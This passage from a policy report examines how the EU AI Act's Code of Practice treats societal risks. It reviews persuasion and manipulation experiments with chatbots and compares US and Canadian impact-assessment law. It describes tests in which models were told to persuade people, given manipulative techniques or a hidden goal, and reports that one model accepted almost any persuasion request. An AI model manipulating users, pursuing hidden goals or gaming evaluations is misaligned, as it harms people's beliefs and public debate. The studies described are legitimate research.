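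Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, withdrew from the drafting in protest, saying the text did not protect people's access to reliable information. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group, warned that the March changes would make it harder to detect AI-generated content and confirm that material is authentic. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice*, the European consumer organisation BEUC accepted that the Act limited what the code could require but thought the drafters had ample room to protect consumers better.

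### What companies said

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues saw the March draft as a sign that the drafters were giving in to corporate pressure. Nearly half of the participants came from industry and only 11 per cent from civil society, according to the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of pro-democracy organisations. These shares make the suspicion reasonable, but they do not show who persuaded the drafters.

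Companies wanted different things. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the March draft, the model-sharing site Hugging Face objected even to the short compulsory list. It considered two of the list's four categories problematic and hard on smaller developers, and wanted developers to focus on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict what AI would be like years later.

Large developers had the most influence over whether the code would succeed, because a voluntary code is of little use if they don't sign it. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that some had said they would not sign an earlier draft. When the final version appeared, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but complained about copyright rules, slower approvals and the possible exposure of trade secrets. Neither company's main complaint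 was about assessing effects on democracy, perhaps because the drafters had already made most of that work optional.

### The final text

The European Commission published the final code on July 10, 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* no longer includes the optional list. Signatories must assess the four specified risks in every case. They must also look for others, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

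For this search, a developer must list the risks its model might pose, drawing on examples that include democratic processes, freedom of expression and information, economic security and the concentration of power. This is a gain for critics of the March draft, because signatories can no longer skip these subjects entirely.

The developer then analyses each risk on the list. An appendix names three essential characteristics, repeated from Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Six further characteristics contribute to the judgment: whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, develops quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people or events cause disproportionate harm.

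If a risk qualifies as systemic, the developer must write scenarios of how it could happen, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and monitor the model after release. The developer may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. This condition covers societal effects, but only those the developer has identified as systemic risks.

The chairs who drafted the chapter wanted few effects to qualify. In a statement published alongside the chapter, they asked the Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had assumed that five to fifteen companies would have these duties.

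The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the final code's references to democratic processes and harmful manipulation but found them too vague to capture the risks to elections and civic participation. It also complained that the code covers risks to democracy only under manipulation. That is not quite right, because the code also includes democratic processes among its examples for the wider search for risks. But manipulation is the only listed risk concerning public debate that a developer cannot drop after its own analysis.

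### A model that weakens local journalism

Suppose people in a town ask a chatbot what the council decided last night or why a school is closing. The chatbot answers accurately, using reports from the local newspaper, so fewer people visit the newspaper's website. Advertising and subscriptions fall, and after five years the newspaper closes. The chatbot then has little to use except the council's own press releases.

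Under the final code, the developer would first have to list this risk. Losing independent reports about the council affects access to information and local democracy, which are among the examples the developer must draw on.

Under the code, the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities. The developer would say that search engines, social media and older chatbots have taken readers away from newspapers too. Publishers could reply that readers stopped opening the articles only when models became good enough to replace them. The code's wording favours the developer. It lists whether a risk grows with a model's capabilities separately, as a contributing characteristic rather than an essential one. If such growth were enough to make a risk specific, the separate entry would be unnecessary.

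The other two essential characteristics are easier to satisfy. The closure of one newspaper would not affect the EU market, but the closure of hundreds across several countries might. That would be a market effect in the ordinary sense, because newspapers sell advertising and subscriptions. The effect could also spread along the value chain if search engines and phone assistants used the same model.

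Some contributing characteristics also favour assessment. The risk grows with the number of users, and the damage is hard to reverse because closed newspapers seldom reopen. Others weigh against it, since the damage is slow and does not depend on a few people or events. None of these characteristics would matter if the developer had already concluded that the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities.

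The developer would not have to assess the newspaper's decline as harmful manipulation either, because nobody is strategically distorting what the town's residents believe. If a political party used the model to fill the gap with fake local news sites, the developer would have to assess the model's ability to help with such a campaign, but still not the loss of readers that made room for it.

A developer could therefore list the risk to local journalism, decide that it was not systemic and release the model without studying that risk. It would have to keep a record of key decisions in case the AI Office asked for it, but it would not necessarily have to publish its reasons. A more cautious developer that accepted the risk as systemic would have to assess it fully and could not release the model until it found the risk acceptable. The code gives companies a reason to doubt that a risk is systemic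 when they decide what to study.

### What signatories do now

By July 30, 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the code, while Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta could opt out of the code without consequence, as the European Partnership for Democracy complained, but the Act still requires it to assess systemic risks and show by other means that it has done so.

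OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, is the company's public summary of how it follows the code. OpenAI describes a structured search for systemic risks, but it ends up with the four categories that the code specifies. OpenAI does not say in the summary whether it considered and rejected effects on courts or the press.

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation seems to fall short even of the code's compulsory part. The code requires developers to define measurable risk levels for each of its four specified risks, including manipulation, and allows other criteria only for other risks. It also requires them to estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk. OpenAI has set no levels for manipulation and says it currently makes these estimates only for the other three specified risks. It prefers to monitor for manipulation after release, but the code requires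 both this monitoring and tests before release.

If a company with OpenAI's resources has no measurable levels for manipulation, the one compulsory risk that concerns public debate, then making a subject compulsory has not been enough to produce a working method. OpenAI says its work on manipulation is at an early stage, and the confidential framework it must give the AI Office may contain more than the public summary.

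The duties on developers have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Acting through the AI Office, it can now demand documents, test models, order a developer to withdraw a model from the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is not clear whether the Office has challenged a developer for leaving out a risk. The chairs warned in 2025 that the Office needed many more technical staff and recommended that its AI safety unit grow to 100 people.

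The Office could widen the assessments without rewriting the code. When signatories list possible risks, they must take into account relevant information that the Office sends them or publishes. The Office could send them evidence on local news and ask for the records of any developer that still chose not to study it. To make a convincing case, it would need to show how much of the newspapers' decline came from the most advanced models, and how much from search engines, social media and advertising losses that began long before chatbots.

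## Whether effects on institutions and public discourse can be measured and attributed

Any societal study would have difficulty separating the effects of AI from other causes, as the AI Office would with local newspapers. A release condition also needs effects that someone can measure before a model is on the market, while separate studies could wait for evidence from real use.

A study of societal effects has to measure a change, such as a shift in opinion or a longer wait for a court hearing, and then show that a particular model or developer caused it, which is called *attribution*. A decision about one model depends on its *marginal effect*, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it but with rival models still available. Researchers can now measure persuasion fairly well in experiments with volunteers, but they know much less about effects on institutions.

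### What persuasion experiments show

In a typical persuasion experiment, volunteers rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and then rate their agreement again. A randomly chosen control group does something else instead of talking to the chatbot, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the conversation.

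*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the largest study of this kind. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Leading models shifted opinion by about 9 to 12 points. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but the British study was far larger.

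Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots during real election campaigns. About 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compare this with political advertising, which they think changes vote choices by less than one point. The chatbots had a larger effect in Canada and Poland, around ten points according to Smithsonian Magazine, perhaps because most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump.

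*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and were paid to research them, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, after a longer interval than anyone had before.

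| Experiment | People persuaded | Comparison | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 in the UK | No persuasive conversation | About 9 to 12 points for leading models | 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | About 2,300 in the US | Chatbots for rival candidates | 2 to 3 points | About a third after one month |
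| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923, including those in a donation experiment | Chat on a neutral topic; human persuaders | 12.9 points for AI, 7.3 for humans | 1.9 points for AI after 5 to 10 months; none detectable for humans |

The last row gives the immediate effect among the people who answered the later survey. By then, about 14 per cent of AI's effect remained. The lasting change from one conversation was small, but people who talk to a chatbot every week might hear the same argument many times, and nobody has tested whether the effects accumulate.

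These experiments measure how much a model changes the views of paid participants. Conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would choose to debate bus fares or planning law with a chatbot for that long. In the American election experiment, participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A developer also cannot learn before release how many people will see a model's messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this number can matter more for mass persuasion than how persuasive a message is.

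In the experiments, the number of factual claims made in a conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. When the researchers slowed AI to human typing speed and limited its messages to human length, its lead over the debaters disappeared. Counting claims is cheaper than measuring opinion, so a developer could do it automatically as a rough early warning of persuasiveness. But the models had been told to argue with facts, so the count might be a poor measure of how persuasive a chatbot is when it relies on flattery or friendship.

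Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Persuasion scores alone would not reveal this loss of accuracy, so an experiment meant to inform judgments about public debate should check whether the claims are true as well as measure the change in opinion.

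In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that chatbots can lead people to question conspiracy theories. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and a chatbot answered that evidence point by point. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. Costello and others have since shown that chatbots can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories. An experiment before release cannot predict whether people will use chatbots to reduce belief in conspiracy theories or to spread it.

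### Google DeepMind's test for manipulation

Google DeepMind has done more than most developers to connect such experiments to a release decision. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, September 2025) announced a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to add to severe harm. The company reviews a safety case before launching a model that has reached one of its thresholds.

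Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the threshold to Gemini 3 Pro. Researchers recruited 610 people online. Some talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, while others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers then measured changes in opinion and asked whether participants would sign a petition or donate to a cause. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that the new model was well below the threshold and released it.

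*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach in nine larger studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering investments and health supplements as well as public policy. The results varied widely. On public policy, AI strengthened people's existing beliefs more often than flashcards did. On health, a model with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate strengthened them less often than flashcards did. Results from India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so a company that tests only British volunteers can't assume its findings apply elsewhere.

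The researchers also counted manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or fear. These appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's responses on public policy when it was told to use them and in 8.8 per cent when it was not, yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing minds. This is awkward for a developer, which can count such techniques easily but needs volunteers to find out whether they work.

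Ethics also limits what these studies can show. Akbulut and colleagues could not deliberately cause participants real harm, so they used invented charities, investment funds and supplements. Giving up part of a £3 bonus is a change in behaviour, but it is far from severe harm. Google DeepMind's report does not specify how large an effect would trigger its alert, and it calls both the threshold and its assessment exploratory. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, likewise describes manipulation testing as at an early stage and cybersecurity testing as quite mature.

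Other tests measure whether a model will attempt harmful persuasion at all. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models almost always refused to argue for extreme positions, while Gemini 3 Pro accepted almost any persuasion request. Google DeepMind's outside testers had sent the same model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and reported few overtly harmful answers. Both findings may be accurate, since the prompts and the definitions of harm differed. Without an agreed test, a developer could choose the one that gives the more flattering result.

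### How many people a study needs

Small effects on public opinion require very large studies to detect. Suppose half the people in a comparison group support a proposal, and researchers want to know whether talking to a chatbot changes that share. If each group has *n* people, the two shares will typically differ by about √(0.5/*n*) through chance alone, an amount called the standard error of the difference.

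Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (the study's "power"). Meeting both standards requires the real difference, *d*, to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 2.8 × √(0.5/*n*), where *n* is the number of people in each group. Solving for *n* gives 3.92/*d*², or roughly 4/*d*².

Halving the effect a study is meant to detect quadruples the number of people it needs. Detecting a difference of five percentage points takes about 1,600 people per group, one point takes 40,000, and 0.2 points takes a million.

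If a chatbot moves its users by two points but only one voter in ten discusses politics with it, the average shift across the electorate is 0.2 points, which is a realistic size. A shift that small could decide an election. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 0.24 points, and if 0.2 per cent of voters had switched from him to Trump, the margin would have changed by 0.4 points, enough to reverse the result. An effect can therefore be important and still be too small for almost any experiment to detect.

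Researchers can recruit fewer people if they also ask each person's opinion before the experiment. If the first answer explains four fifths of the variation in the second, they need only a fifth as many people. This is one reason persuasion experiments with about a thousand conversations per group can detect differences of a few points. Asking beforehand helps less with outcomes that have no earlier measurement, such as whether a first-time voter turns out.

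The calculation also shows that a small safety test can rule out little. Google DeepMind's report compares 421 people who talked to a chatbot with 189 who read flashcards. For an outcome that about half of people choose, a comparison of that size would reliably detect only a difference of around 12 percentage points or more. Even if 421 people had talked to each of the two Gemini models, the test could easily have missed a difference of less than ten points between them. The lack of a significant increase with the new model is therefore weak evidence that it was no more manipulative than the old one.

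### What companies can see after release

After release, a developer can examine millions of real conversations. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study used an AI classifier to look for conversations that might make a user's beliefs about reality less accurate, replace their values with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values. One warning sign was a user sending a partner messages exactly as Claude had written them.

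Severe cases were rare. The classifier found a serious risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, and of distorted actions in about one in 6,000. But at ten million conversations a day, the first rate alone would mean more than 7,000 cases. Milder cases were much more common. The rate of moderate and severe cases had risen over the previous year, and the researchers could not determine why. Users tended to rate these conversations more favourably than others, so a company that relied on customer satisfaction would miss the problem.

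No test before release could have produced these figures, but they show only the potential for harm. The researchers could not see what most people did after closing the chat, or what the same people would have done after talking to a rival chatbot or a forceful friend instead. The study also looked at individuals rather than institutions. If a court clerk spends time checking a false citation that Claude produced, the delay never appears in Anthropic's records because the clerk is not part of the conversation.

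Researchers can follow people for longer by recruiting them. In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss a particular kind of subject. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. However, participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't measure the effect of using one at all.

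### What social media research found

Researchers have spent much longer studying whether social media changes politics, and with far more people. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram with users who had agreed to take part. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, studied more than 40,000 of them. For three months, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. They spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but the researchers found no measurable change in polarisation.

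Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2024) paid about 35,000 people to stop using Facebook or Instagram, some for the six weeks before the election and the rest for one week. They, too, found little effect on political attitudes. These are unusually good studies of a product that many people blame for political division, but they could not have detected the smallest effects that might decide a close election.

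The academics had the final say over what their papers reported, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, and that the share of misinformation in users' feeds had fallen by about a quarter. Users in the comparison group therefore saw less misinformation than usual, which makes the experiment less informative about Facebook in normal times than about those months. An AI developer that knew about a study could similarly adjust its model while the study was running.

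Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) studied X, formerly Twitter, without needing the company's permission. About 1,250 volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds to show them more or fewer posts hostile to the opposing party or to democratic norms. After ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, those who saw fewer felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. Researchers could use a similar extension to collect volunteers' chatbot conversations without the developer's permission.

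A second experiment on X suggests that harm may be difficult to correct after release. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved to the right on several political questions, but those who switched away from it did not move back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off.

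This may help explain why the Meta experiments found so little, since they took something away from people who had used it for years. Studies of AI could have the same flaw. If an agency removed a chatbot from a welfare office for a month and claims took longer, the delay would show how much the staff now relied on the chatbot, but not how well they would be working if they had never had it.

### Courts, peer review and public consultations

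Very few researchers have studied institutions directly, and most of them measured how often people use AI, not whether the institution works better or worse. For courts, the best-known source is the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of more than a thousand cases in which a court found that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a false citation. The number has grown quickly, perhaps partly because judges and opposing lawyers have started looking for such errors. The database also omits well-drafted complaints written with AI that contain no mistakes but still add to a court's workload. There appears to be no published randomised study of how chatbots affect court delays or the quality of rulings.

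The evidence is better for scientific peer review, largely because some AI conferences publish their reviews. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) compared the wording of reviews from before and after the release of ChatGPT. They estimated that AI had substantially written or altered between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the text in reviews for four conferences, with more in reviews submitted close to the deadline. Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues (2024) found that borderline papers at one of these conferences were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted if they had an AI-assisted review. The researchers matched similar papers, but reviewers who use AI may be more generous even without it, so the estimate is less reliable than one from an experiment.

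The following year, the same conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, ran an experiment in which an AI system sent private suggestions to randomly chosen reviewers whose comments were vague or unprofessional. The trial covered more than 20,000 reviews, and 27 per cent of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. Independent readers generally preferred the revised versions. This favourable result is among the clearest findings about AI's effect on an institution. However, the experiment tested a tool that the organisers designed for the purpose, not the chatbots that reviewers were already using on their own.

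The evidence on consultations is older and mainly shows that public bodies are vulnerable to machine-written submissions. In 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, sent 1,001 machine-written comments to a US government consultation about health coverage in Idaho. They made up more than half of all the comments, and he later withdrew them. People he surveyed could not tell them from human comments. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2023) sent about 32,000 letters to more than 7,000 state legislators, some written by students and some by an AI model. The legislators answered the machine-written letters almost as often as the students' letters. Both studies used models from before ChatGPT, and neither shows how often such campaigns happen or whether they have changed a policy.

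Courts and agencies already record filing dates, waiting times and appeals, so missing data is not the main reason for the lack of studies. Researchers could compare courts whose users adopted chatbots early with courts whose users adopted them later. But there is no list of which litigants used a chatbot, and courts also get busier because of recessions, new laws and staff cuts. The United States has only 94 federal district courts, so researchers could not study thousands of them, as they can with volunteers.

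### Rival models and spillovers

Even a well-measured change is hard to attribute to one model. Suppose a new chatbot would lead to 1,000 extra complaints in a court each year. If the developer didn't release it, most of those litigants would probably use a competitor's chatbot, and perhaps 800 of the complaints would be filed anyway. The model's marginal effect is then 200 complaints, although the court still has to deal with all 1,000.

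The same problem arises with persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues gave a small open model that can run on a laptop extra training in choosing persuasive replies. This raised its effect on opinion from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded the effect of the GPT-4o version that OpenAI released in August 2024. Delaying a more advanced model would therefore not stop a determined propagandist from obtaining a persuasive model. Researchers can still compare models, however. A later version of GPT-4o moved opinion 3.5 points further than the August version, and OpenAI could have measured that difference before release.

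*Spillovers* occur when a chatbot's effects reach people who do not use it. Suppose a chatbot shifts its users' opinions by two points, and those users then shift their friends' opinions by one. An experiment that compares users with friends would find an effect of one point instead of two. To avoid this, researchers can give or withhold access by town instead of by individual, but people in the same town resemble one another, so each additional person provides less information.

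Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of people sampled in each town and ρ is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between towns. With 1,000 people per town and a ρ of only 0.01, the multiplier is about 11. Detecting a one-point effect would then take 440,000 people across 440 towns in each group. The developer would also have to keep the chatbot out of half the towns, and residents of those towns would have to avoid competing chatbots.

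Governments and companies sometimes create a comparison by accident. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools that get around internet blocks. The researchers could make a clean estimate of how much programmers depended on ChatGPT in the short term, but they could learn little about slower effects because people got around the block almost at once.

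### What can be known, and when

Before release, a developer can learn most about the model's own answers. If a chatbot gives the wrong voter registration date about 1 per cent of the time, roughly 10,000 test questions are enough to estimate the rate to within 0.2 percentage points. A computer can ask that many in an afternoon, whereas detecting a 0.2-point change in voters' behaviour would take two million people. A few thousand volunteers are enough to show whether the model is much more persuasive than its predecessor, or whether officials in a simulated welfare office notice when its advice is wrong. Some of these results are good enough to justify correcting a model before launch, but none of them show how many people will ask about registration, or how an office will work after three years of using the model.

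Those facts become available only after release, and some only if someone collected baseline data beforehand. An agency can tell whether welfare staff are losing the ability to decide claims unaided only if it tested them before they began to rely on AI. A court that starts recording which filings involved a chatbot only after a backlog appears will have no earlier records for comparison. The developer's usage records show what people asked for and the institution's records show what happened next, so the two are far more informative together.

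Nobody is likely to establish how much of a fall in public trust came from one model, because people use several chatbots, read social media and argue with one another about what they have read. Even the combined effect of all chatbots on a democracy may remain uncertain, because researchers would need a similar country without chatbots for comparison, and people in nearly every country can now use one.

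## What required impact assessments have done in other industries

For more than fifty years, lawmakers have required studies of uncertain effects in other industries, usually through an *impact assessment*, a procedure for studying a project or product before someone decides on it. The record of these assessments helps to show whether a compulsory study changes the decision, which better measurement would not settle.

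Impact assessment laws differ in what happens after the study. Some create only a *duty to study*, so the responsible body may go ahead however bad the findings are, as long as it has examined and published them. Others add a *power to refuse*, which lets an official stop the project based on the findings. Making such studies a condition of releasing an AI model would require a power to refuse, but a duty to study could be enough for studies separate from the release decision.

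### Environmental review in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) is the model for impact assessment laws around the world. It applies when a federal agency plans to build, fund or permit something, which happens over 100,000 times a year (Congressional Research Service, *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, 2025). If the environmental effects could be significant, the agency must write an environmental impact statement that describes them and compares the project with alternatives. The agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, answers them in a final version and then records its decision. It is responsible for the statement, although a company that wants a permit often pays the consultants who draft it.

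NEPA does not require the agency to choose the least harmful option. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency can report that a dam will ruin a river's fisheries and then build the dam, unless some other law forbids it. A judge can set aside an approval that rests on an inadequate study, but the agency may correct the study and approve the same project again.

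Critics mainly complain about delay. AP's *House Passes Bill Speeding Permitting Review for Energy and Infrastructure* (2025) cited a finding that reviews often run nearly 600 pages and take nearly five years. Those figures are close to official averages, which a few extreme cases pull upwards. The Council on Environmental Quality (2019), the White House office that oversees the reviews, found that draft statements averaged 586 pages, with a median of 403. The council's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) reports that the median time from announcement to final statement was 3.2 years for 2010 to 2018 and 2.2 years for 2024. Agencies finished 542 of the 1,903 statements within two years, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

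The Council could not tell how much of that time agencies spent on the study and how much waiting for money, the applicant or Congress. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, concluded from its own analysis that environmental studies are rarely the main cause of a project's delay. About 99 per cent of reviews never need a full statement. Shorter reviews took the Department of Transportation 9.6 months on average, but that figure covers only those the department both began and completed between 2021 and 2023, so it leaves out the slowest.

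Lawsuits under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) are rarer than its reputation suggests. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) found that opponents challenged about one in 450 decisions in court. The rate is much higher for large pipelines and power projects that need a full environmental impact statement. An agency that expects a lawsuit also has a reason to write a longer document.

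NEPA has provoked a strong political reaction even though it gives agencies no power to refuse a project. In December 2025 the House voted 221 to 196 to limit reviews and lawsuits, with eleven Democrats in favour. In September 2026 Senate negotiators from both parties agreed on a bill that would set a two-year deadline for full environmental impact statements and give opponents 150 days to sue. According to the National Law Review's *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement on Permitting Reform Text* (2026), the bill also confirms that NEPA is a procedure for informing decisions, not dictating them. AI developers who expect a study requirement to slow them down can therefore point to NEPA, even if nobody proposes to let the study block a release.

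### Whether the statements change anything

*Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that public comments on impact statements change agency decisions. The study examined 108 impact statements from a 22-year period and found that comments led to substantive changes in 62 per cent of the decisions. In 42 per cent, the agency changed its plans for reducing harm. It switched to an entirely new preferred option in somewhere between 11 and 20 per cent (the abstract gives two inconsistent figures). These findings rely on the agencies' own explanations, and agencies have some reason to overstate how much the comments influenced them.

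*NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate* (Ruple and Capone, 2016) examined the damage predicted in environmental impact statements for oil and gas projects in the Mountain West. It found that predicted impacts fell mostly between the draft and final statements and changed little afterwards. They fell more where the agency had considered more alternatives. Other laws, such as those on clean air, explained part of the reduction but not all of it.

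If that pattern holds generally, much of the benefit comes from letting outsiders read a draft while the plan can still change. An AI developer that publishes its analysis on launch day doesn't give them that chance.

A duty to study effects can also change an organisation's staff and internal discussions. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) gives the example of an agency that must hire fisheries scientists to study its projects' effects on fish. These scientists probably care about fish and will bring that view into internal discussions. Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) described this process at the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. An AI developer that had to study effects on courts would similarly have to employ people who understand courts, though it could exclude them from the release decision.

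None of this research has a comparison group of similar projects without a review, so nobody knows how many of the changes would have happened anyway. An agency could also propose something worse than it wants, then take credit for improving it. *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?* describes the evidence on what impact assessments achieve as "scant", despite how common they are. Project opponents quote the statements in their campaigns, but Legal Planet's *NEPA as a political tool* (2025) found little systematic evidence on whether this helps them. Half a century of experience suggests that the statements often modify projects but seldom stop them.

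### Effects too remote to count

Any law that requires a study has to limit how far the investigators must look. The leading American case on that limit concerned something close to an institutional effect. In March 1979, one of two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident while the other was shut down for refuelling. When the owner wanted to restart the undamaged reactor, a group of residents said this would harm their mental health and their communities. They argued that local institutions had already lost citizens' confidence during the crisis, and that living with the possibility of another accident would weaken those institutions further.

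In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the nuclear regulator did not have to consider distress or lost confidence caused by people's awareness that an accident might happen, however serious the harm. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) covers the physical environment, and an effect counts only if it has "a reasonably close causal relationship" to a physical change. The regulator did have to consider warm water entering the river and the chance of an accident. The Court added that "time and resources are simply too limited" to extend the Act that far.

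In 2025 the Supreme Court again narrowed what agencies must study. A federal board had approved about 85 miles of railway in Utah, mainly to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The board did not study in detail the extra drilling in the basin or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast, and a lower court found its review inadequate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), all eight justices who took part in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* disagreed with the lower court. The majority held that an agency may leave out the effects of separate projects even if they are foreseeable, and that judges should defer to its choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness". NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted 13 later appeals, of which agencies won 92 per cent.

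A chatbot's effect on court delays also depends on the choices of litigants and judges. Congress could write a new law that covers such effects, so neither ruling prevents a societal study. But if the law left the scope vague, a developer could omit the slowest and most indirect effects, and judges would probably allow the omission.

Three of the justices in the railway case gave a narrower reason that is more relevant to AI. They said the board did not need to study the consequences of carrying oil because it could not lawfully have rejected the railway over what it would carry. On that reasoning, an agency has a duty to study an effect only if it has the power to act on the findings. If lawmakers wanted AI developers to study effects on courts without giving any authority the power to block a release, they would have to state another purpose for the study, such as helping courts prepare.

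### Canada's wider assessment

Canada's Impact Assessment Act of 2019 applies mainly to large projects on a government list, such as mines, pipelines and dams. Assessors must consider a project's health, social and economic effects as well as its environmental ones, both good and bad, and whether those effects would differ between groups in the population. They must also consider the rights of Indigenous peoples and the project's contribution to sustainability. The company prepares the main study and bears much of the cost, and a federal agency or an independent panel then writes its own report. A minister or the cabinet decides whether the project's harmful effects are justified in the public interest, and the company may not build without that decision.

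The province of Alberta challenged the Act, and in October 2023 the Supreme Court of Canada found its main scheme unconstitutional by five votes to two. Canadian provinces control most mining and many other local projects. The majority had little objection to collecting information about a wide range of effects, but it objected that the federal government could then refuse a project because of effects that the constitution leaves to the provinces. Parliament amended the Act in 2024 to tie the decision more closely to federal matters such as fisheries. A law can therefore require studies of more effects than the government may lawfully use as grounds for refusal. This would also matter in the European Union, where member states run their own courts and schools.

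Very few projects had completed the new process when the Court ruled, so there is little evidence of how well it works. An older Canadian case shows the risk of rejecting a project on social grounds. In 2007 a review panel recommended rejecting a proposed quarry and shipping terminal at Whites Point, Nova Scotia, largely because the quarry would conflict with the community's "core values". The federal and provincial governments both followed its advice.

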